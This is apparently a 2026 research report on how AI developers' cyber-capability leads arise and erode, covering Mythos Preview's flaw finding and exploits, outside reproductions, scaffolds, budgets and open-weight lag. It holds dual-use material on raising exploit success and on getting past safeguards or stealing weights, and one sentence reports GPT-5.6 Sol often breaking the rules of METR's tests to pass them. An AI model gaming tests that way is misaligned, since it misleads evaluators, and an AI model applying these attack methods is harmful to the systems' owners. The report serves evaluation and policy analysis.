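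Extra spending also helps some models more than others. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6% on Cybench with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 74.4% with the full $2.10. GPT-5.5 gained less than three points, because it had already solved most of the exercises within the lower limit. On defensive work, where the agent has to search security logs, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20 added less than one point. A large budget may therefore help an attacker more than an investigator.

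Sometimes the developer can run a model with more computing than it sells to customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, within a $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it told ARC Prize, which runs the test, that the public version did not offer the preview's level of computing.

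Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects that how fast a state or group can process tokens, rather than how many hackers it employs, will limit its hacking. If so, computing power would give some governments, as well as some companies, capabilities that others lack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* similarly suggests that automated searches for flaws could favour countries with a lot of computing power.

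### Scaffold and settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a clear example of how much a scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and short notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted its oldest part.

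OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion with compaction, which means summarising a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public set of games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The effect persisted in a much stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory, for about $19,000. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so anyone who saw only the 17.5% would have badly underestimated the model.

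OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and any API customer could turn them on. Outsiders just didn't know how much the settings mattered until OpenAI published its post. Some parts of a developer's system do stay private. ARC Prize can have OpenAI's service carry the model's reasoning forward but can't read that reasoning. A developer can also build a scaffold and never publish it. Outsiders then have to write their own, which some have done successfully even for small models.

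Settings can also change which company appears to lead. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, though OpenAI had not used the official test software. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

### Further training and access to the model's internals

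A developer can keep training its model for a particular job. OpenAI's olympiad effort began with a team of three only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. The team was very small for such a result, but it worked inside a company that already had frontier models and the computers to train them, which three equally able mathematicians at a university would not have had.

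A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI tested an early checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI does not say what Anthropic had changed, but further training is the obvious explanation. An outsider who judged the model by the early checkpoint would have underestimated what Anthropic had a few weeks later.

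Training can also make a test result hard to interpret. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, then tuned the public o3 for chat and other products. The two versions differed in both training and computing, so nobody can attribute the preview's higher score to just one of these differences.

A developer has access to a model's internals, so it can record and alter what happens inside the network as it runs. It can use this access to work out why the model fails at something and then correct the fault, whereas a customer of a hosted model sees only the output. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much capability this adds, because a developer that finds such a fault will usually fix it by retraining the model.

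An outsider can do all of this with an open-weight model, often cheaply, as the removal of Llama 2's safety training showed. The main obstacle is that outsiders don't have the weights of the developer's own model. They can train an open model further to improve it at a chosen task, but if it starts out much weaker, they will probably need far more training to reach the same result, if they can reach it at all.

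### Private data, specialists and laboratories

Some capabilities depend on resources outside the model, such as data, experts and equipment. These can be what economists call complements to the model, meaning that each is worth more with the other. Google's engineers, for example, use an internal coding assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data, according to AI Frontiers. A rival with an equally good general model would still lack Google's code.

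A model depends more on other resources, such as specialists and follow-up work, in biology than in software. Anthropic's in-house protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In one study, the model used protein-design tools without human help and matched or beat skilled operators. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 protein targets, and Anthropic was still investigating those candidates when it announced the results. The model could therefore replace some of the specialists' labour, but showing that a candidate would make a good drug still required further work.

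Finding out what a model can do can also require data that only one company holds. Anthropic asked its models to predict how changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from unpublished work by Dyno Therapeutics, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. An outsider would have needed comparable unpublished data to check the claim, even with full access to Mythos 5.

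An outsider with strong resources of its own, such as a good laboratory, can sometimes match a result without the model. Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem published a study that supported it. Anthropic presented this as evidence that the model's hypothesis was good. It also suggests that, for this one hypothesis, a good laboratory could reach the same conclusion without the model.

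In cybersecurity, the need for specialists is becoming less of a barrier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches this conclusion. Software is also much easier to obtain than a laboratory, and a hacker usually finds out within minutes whether an exploit works. A developer's lead in hacking therefore depends mostly on the model and what people are allowed to do with it. In biology, a developer could keep its lead even after the weights were released, if nobody else had the data or could run the experiments.

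### How the six sources fail

The sources of a developer's advantage differ in what removes them, how quickly they can disappear and whether the developer can restore its lead. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Source | What removes it | How fast | Can the developer restore the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | A rival trains an equal model, or a thief copies the file | Months for training, immediately for theft | Only with a better model |
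| Safeguards | The developer grants permission, or a user gets around them | Overnight | Yes, by withdrawing permission or repairing the safeguard |
| Computing budget | An outsider pays for more tokens or hardware | Days, if someone will sell them | Partly, by limiting use of its own service |
| Scaffold and settings | The developer publishes them, or outsiders build their own | Days to months | Only with better ones |
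| Further training and internals | An outsider gets the weights of this model or a comparable one | Soon after the weights arrive | Only with a better model or more training |
| Private data, specialists and laboratories | An outsider collects, hires or builds its own | Months to years | Usually keeps them even if the model spreads |

Permissions are unusual because either the developer or a government can grant or withdraw them at short notice. The US order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic itself (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so some of the company's own staff became outsiders without any change to the weights. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide at the start of July, after Washington relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are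 back online after a two-week government standoff*), though no rival had gained or lost any skill in between.

Stealing a model's weights would remove several of the developer's advantages at once, because the thief could bypass the safeguards, train the model further and inspect its internals. The thief would still need hardware to run the model, a scaffold and any private data. A stolen frontier model would therefore be most dangerous in the hands of a government or a large criminal group that already had these resources.

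### Dividing a gap among the sources: an illustration

Suppose a developer's staff can solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks with their newest model, while a member of the public using the company's current product solves 10. All the numbers in this example are invented. To find out what causes the gap, the developer starts with the public user's situation and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Tasks solved | Gain |
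|---|---|---|
| Public product, small budget, simple scaffold | 10 | – |
| Lift the safeguards | 40 | 30 |
| Allow ten times as many tokens per task | 52 | 12 |
| Use the developer's scaffold and settings | 60 | 8 |
| Switch to the unreleased weights | 72 | 12 |
| Train the model further on similar tasks | 77 | 5 |
| Add private data and a specialist's help | 80 | 3 |

A vetted customer with enough money and the developer's scaffold could complete 60 tasks, only 20 fewer than the developer. Someone without permission would complete 70 fewer with the developer's product, but might do much better with a rival's model or an open one. The developer's lead depends on whom it is compared with, and 80 against 10 is only one such comparison.

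The order of the changes also affects how much of the gain is credited to each one. If the developer had raised the token budget before lifting the safeguards, the extra tokens would have done little, because the model would have used them on tasks it was going to refuse. For example, the score might have risen from 10 to 11, and then to 52 once the safeguards were off. Lifting the safeguards would then account for 41 tasks and the larger budget for 1, instead of the 30 and 12 in the table. The final score is 52 in either order, and neither way of dividing the gain is more correct than the other.

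One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. For these two changes, permission is credited with (30 + 41) / 2 = 35.5 tasks and the budget with (12 + 1) / 2 = 6.5, which add up to the full gain of 42. Six sources have 720 possible orders, but these involve only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of conditions, so the developer would need 64 sets of test results. A vetted customer could test at most eight of these combinations, the ones that vary only permission, budget and scaffold, and only if the developer shared its scaffold. For the other 56, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's figures.

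## Testing a claim of exclusivity: Claude Mythos Preview

Few people outside Anthropic could use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but outsiders could check whether other models matched the results Anthropic had published. Over the following months, several security companies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI examined the claim of exclusivity. Some concluded that public models could do much the same, and others that Mythos Preview was well ahead. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates finding flaws from building exploits for them.

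### What Anthropic measured

Most of Anthropic's numbers were about exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a broader test on about 1,000 open-source projects, the researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means taking full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

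The evidence on finding flaws was mostly examples, and outsiders focused on two of them. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let anyone on the internet take over a machine running its file-sharing service. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

Anthropic's scaffold was simple. Anthropic gave the model a copy of the software, tools to run and debug it, and a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked the reports. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would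 succeed.

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no patch, so Anthropic could not safely describe them and outsiders could not check them. The comparisons with Opus 4.6 also did not show how well outsiders could do with the best models and tools available to them.

### Recognising a flaw when shown where to look

The best-known challenge, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, appeared within two days of the announcement. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose own AI system finds and repairs software flaws, so the company competes with what Anthropic was offering. He gave eight small, cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, along with some background on where its data came from, and asked them to assess its security. Each model got one request and no tools.

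All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (another word for weights) for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on what happens when very large numbers wrap around. One model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, and another solved part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a security company's advantage lies in its scaffold and expertise. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells both, but Fort published the full transcripts so that others could check his results.

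Critics objected that Fort had removed the hard part by showing the models where to look. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and the main difficulty is noticing that one function among many thousands is wrong. Fort acknowledged that the models would do no better, and probably worse, if they had to search a whole codebase. Some of his prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how numbers wrap around.

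False alarms were another problem. Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that flagged two-thirds of all sound functions would produce more than 6,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions. The repaired function looks almost identical to the flawed one, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower, but even 600 false alarms would be too many for a small team of volunteers to check.

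Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models the complete files containing the two flaws and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model tried eight times, and none gave a fully correct account of either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. On FreeBSD, it named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. When given only the flawed FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised the nature of the problem in all eight runs.

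These results support the objection, but they don't show that Mythos Preview would have done better under the same conditions. Semgrep had no access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's OpenBSD discovery came from a search with about a thousand runs. With only eight tries at the file, Mythos Preview might have missed the flaw too.

### Scanning whole codebases

Fort answered the objection in *System Over Model* with a deliberately basic scanner that examines every file in a codebase without ever running the code. A small model first writes a briefing on what each file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses that briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and rejects those that seem wrong.

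Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, using six models and three runs per model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw every time, three smaller models found it twice, and Qwen3 32B found it once. On the repaired file, one of the 18 runs wrongly reported the same flaw, compared with 12 of 18 in the earlier test. However, this score counts only false alarms about that flaw, not any other mistaken reports the scanner may have made about the file.

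He then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. With help from coding assistants, Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner had rated highest, and several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one and prepared a fix. Another was a 26-year-old memory error in networking code. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity when Fort wrote.

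This is good evidence that outsiders could find old, unknown flaws in a major operating system without Mythos Preview and without knowing where to look. But the $100 does not include the time people spent on the review, and nobody knows how many of the other findings were real. Fort also reported no success with the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and he expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities AISLE's full system had found.

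Another security company, Vidoc, did find the OpenBSD flaw with a public model. In Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model divided a file into sections, and separate agents then examined one section each. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The weights were the same, so the scaffold and instructions probably made the difference. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, on every run, but only came close on two other examples from Anthropic's announcement.

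Vidoc's researchers knew which file to examine, and they put the cost at under $30 per file. At $30 each, Anthropic's $20,000 OpenBSD budget would pay to examine about 660 files, so an outsider with that budget would have needed to rank the flawed file among the 660 most promising. Anthropic's scaffold also relied on a ranking. Opus 4.6 might have been able to produce one nearly as good, but Vidoc did not test this.

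### One flaw in curl

The curl project gave Mythos Preview a very different test. Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project never got direct access to the model, but someone who had access scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code for the project.

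The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it as low severity. The team judged three others to be false alarms and the fifth an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, though he noted that the earlier tools had the advantage of being used when easy bugs were still plentiful.

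Later discoveries show that many vulnerabilities remained in curl after the scan, although Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which people had found in a community effort after the Mythos report. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned it. In October, the project prepared fixes for 22 more, including one of high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

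The May scan therefore missed flaws that other people found soon afterwards. This counts against the idea that one scan with Mythos Preview finds every flaw. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do with more runs, because Stenberg doesn't report how much compute the scan used, and nobody ran a rival model on the same version of the code with the same budget.

A later scan shows why the number of reports is a poor measure. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses.

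Mythos also did poorly on a common type of flaw in web applications, where the application fails to check permission and so lets a user open somebody else's records. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers four codebases with 144 known flaws of this type. Mythos found 20, a recall (the share of real flaws found) of 13.9%. Its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 80%. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had the same precision and a recall of 23.5%. The comparison is rough because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and graded its answers by a different method from the other models' answers. Still, the results don't support the idea that Mythos led at finding every kind of flaw.

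### Building exploits

Outsiders also matched one of Anthropic's exploits. FreeBSD published its patch for the flaw on 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Three days later, the security firm Calif.io used Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits in about four hours, according to the timeline in flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an outside company had exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6, but pointed out that people had guided the model, while Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw without help.

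That difference affects how much expert time exploitation takes more than whether outsiders can do it. A few hours is little time to spend on one important target. At four hours per flaw, however, exploits for 100 equally simple flaws would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Anthropic also described the FreeBSD flaw as relatively straightforward, so harder ones would probably take an expert much longer.

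Epoch AI made the broadest comparison, in June 2026. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A model that is 7 months ahead of trend has reached a score that the trend would have reached 7 months later, which is not the same as a 7-month lead over competitors. If two models of about the same age are 7 and 3 months ahead, the gap between them is 4 months of progress at the earlier pace, and here the intervals around the two estimates overlap. Epoch still regarded Mythos Preview as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, because of large gaps on the newer and harder tests. Some of the scores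 in the index came from the developers.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

Many people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. Epoch attributes this partly to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's members received in April was considerably stronger.

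In AISI's tests, whether Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 depended on which Mythos checkpoint was compared. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The early Mythos checkpoint was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on the industrial simulation, which no other model had finished.

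Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would give one particular model six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The result on the industrial system, 3 of 10 against none, would occur by chance about 11% of the time. If the two results are independent, chance would favor Mythos Preview this strongly in both only about 2% of the time. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better.

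It is less certain that Mythos Preview was better at comparable cost, because an outsider can make several attempts with GPT-5.5. If each attempt on the company network has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 60% for a single attempt. An outsider could therefore match Mythos Preview there for the same money if GPT-5.5 cost a third as much per attempt. On the industrial system, where GPT-5.5 never succeeded, there is no evidence that more attempts would help. Against a real target, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

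The other reason the models looked equal is that many benchmarks had become too easy. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't show which of them is better. AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks included only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a tight limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved the sixth too. Mistakes in a benchmark can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Epoch estimated that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a large set of past vulnerabilities, gave too little information for a model to find the right flaw. Two models that both score about 95% on it may therefore differ greatly in ability.

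The difference was clearer on harder tests. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working exploits, and ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Both were far from saturated, and they and AISI's simulated attacks account for much of Mythos Preview's lead in Epoch's index.

AISI's simulations were still easier than many real attacks. The model began with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the early checkpoint could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the checkpoint would succeed against well-defended ones.

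### A procedure for testing exclusivity

The disputes over Mythos Preview suggest five steps for testing whether only one actor has a capability.

1. **Name the task.** "Cybersecurity" is too broad, and so is "finding vulnerabilities". The task should specify the type of software, the type of flaw, the number of targets and what counts as success. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers, yet Mythos found only one in seven of the permission flaws in Semgrep's test.

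2. **Fix the budget.** Each side should have the same amount to spend on computing and skilled labour. Project Glasswing gave its members large usage credits, and they reported many more vulnerabilities than before. Epoch could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a more expensive search.

3. **Give the rival its best scaffold.** Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight runs with Semgrep's simple prompt and in all three with Vidoc's scaffold. In Semgrep's August test, the recall of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. A weak scaffold can make an ordinary capability look exclusive.

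4. **Test from start to finish.** A finding test should begin with the whole codebase, and an attack test should end with a working exploit or a completed attack. AISLE's first test began too late, with the right function already selected. AISLE and Vidoc both reproduced some of Anthropic's discoveries with public models, but neither went on to build a working exploit for them.

5. **Count false alarms.** Someone has to check every report, and that work can cost more than the model does.

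Suppose a scan costs *M* and produces *N* reports, of which a share *q* are real, and an expert charges *r* to check each one. The cost per real flaw is then

(*M* + *N* × *r*) / (*N* × *q*)

In an invented example, an expensive model costs $20,000 to run and produces 40 reports, 90% of them real, while a cheap one costs $100 and produces 400 reports, 5% of them real. If each check costs $500, finding and confirming a real flaw costs about $1,100 with the expensive model and $10,000 with the cheap one. If a check costs only $20, the cheap model costs less per real flaw, at about $400 against $580. A program that can confirm crashes automatically lowers the cost of checking, which helps owners of weaker models. A model that can write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real also makes its own reports less expensive to check.

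Anthropic says its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But the model had filtered out weak findings before the contractors saw them. As Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out, nobody can tell whether the showcased examples are representative without knowing how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained.

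Anthropic's claim about exploits has the strongest support. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview could build difficult exploits and complete long simulated attacks with little or no human help, and it did so more reliably than GPT-5.5. For simple flaws, an expert with an older model could get the same result, so Mythos Preview's advantage was that it saved labour. For the hardest tasks, such as the industrial simulation, no tester reported an equal result with another model. None of these tests held total costs equal, so they are better evidence that Mythos Preview was more capable than that nobody else could do the work at comparable cost.

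Mythos Preview is not the only model that can find such flaws. Outsiders used public models to find some of the same ones, and to discover other old flaws for very little money. Mythos Preview may still have found more real flaws per dollar. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Cloudflare, a security company and Glasswing partner, also reported few false alarms. Anthropic's later figures suggest a moderate lead over its public models. In a test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. To settle the question, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and the best public models on the same unexamined code, with equal budgets and good scaffolds, and have experts check every report.

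## How long a lead lasts

OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos models on the main exploit tests within about three months. Open-weight models usually take longer to catch up with the best closed ones, and most estimates from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. After a rival company catches up, both companies can still apply safeguards and choose their customers, but nobody controls who has the capability once an open-weight model reaches it.

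### When rivals matched the Mythos models

On some tests, Anthropic had almost no lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. The two models scored about the same on a set of hard hacking exercises built by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview, each with a standard error of nearly three points. But Mythos Preview led 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, which awards points for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes.

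The first rival to catch up on exploits was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It existed by 26 June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published results for it. Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the GLM models, later listed Sol's scores beside Anthropic's on the model page *GLM-5.3* (2026). The table below takes its figures from that page and includes three open-weight models, with their launch months. Kimi K3 is made by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

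| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: crash a program, given a description of the flaw | 83.8% | 83.6% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: build exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.0% | 76.5% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed within two hours | 181 | 216 | 29 | 36 | 105 |
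| ExploitGym: exploits completed within six hours | 247 | 293 | 39 | 70 | 130 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but the scores must come from the underlying model without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which is in effect Mythos 5. With the safeguards on, Fable passes hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 38.1% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was level with Mythos 5 on two of the tests and completed almost a fifth more exploits on ExploitGym. Small differences in this table mean little, because Z.ai's notes describe its own runs of Chinese models, and the American scores probably come from other tests with different settings. Settings can affect comparisons even between two models from one company. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the more specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber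 on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, but that the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

Mythos 5 is somewhat better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. A rival that matched Mythos 5 had therefore very likely caught up with Mythos Preview too.

The length of Anthropic's lead depends on which dates are compared. METR published its results on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and 122 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model on 24 February. OpenAI's staff must also have had GPT-5.6 Sol for some time before METR published, so the lead from one company's first internal use to the other's was shorter than 122 days. On 2 June, Anthropic had forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6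 to 12 months. OpenAI is only one company, but its model ended Anthropic's exclusivity less than a month after that forecast.

It is harder to tell when a rival has caught up on very long tasks, because the tests can't measure them reliably. METR estimates 50% time horizons, as Lyptus Research does for hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of METR's tests to pass them, so its estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. When METR (2026) counted them as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, far beyond the tests' reliable range. With estimates this uncertain, nobody could tell to within a few months when a rival had caught up.

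Results from AISI's simulated attack on a company network are clearer evidence of how long a lead lasts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack by summer 2026. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the stronger version of Mythos Preview. The four may include Anthropic's own later models, but customers could by then use models capable of an attack that only Mythos Preview could complete in early April.

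### Measuring the open-weight lag

To measure how far behind an open-weight model is, testers look for the date when the best closed models performed as well as the open model does now. They have done this in several ways.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3 months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months, or 8 points, for the period since January. Epoch AI's hacking index works similarly.

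Another method takes one benchmark at a time and counts the months between the first closed model reaching a particular score, such as 40%, and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. In spring 2026, this method gave a lag across 17 benchmarks of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are not published. By this measure, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

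CAISI borrows a method from exam design, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it estimated 800 points for that model and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put the lag at about 8 months because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

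AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking alone, using 70 short tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. Lyptus Research also estimated the lag from its time horizons, as the newsletter *Import AI 452* reported. The most recent figures, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, include a lag on hacking and another on working out furniture assembly from photographs.

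| Measured by | Date | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | The best at each date since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 |
| Threshold count on 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | General ability | The first to cross each score | 4–6 (public tests), 8–10 (private tests) |
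| CAISI | May 2026 | Hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| *Import AI 452*, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking, by time horizon | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | Several, released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 (short tasks), just under 7 (simulated networks) |
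| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | The best available | About 7 |
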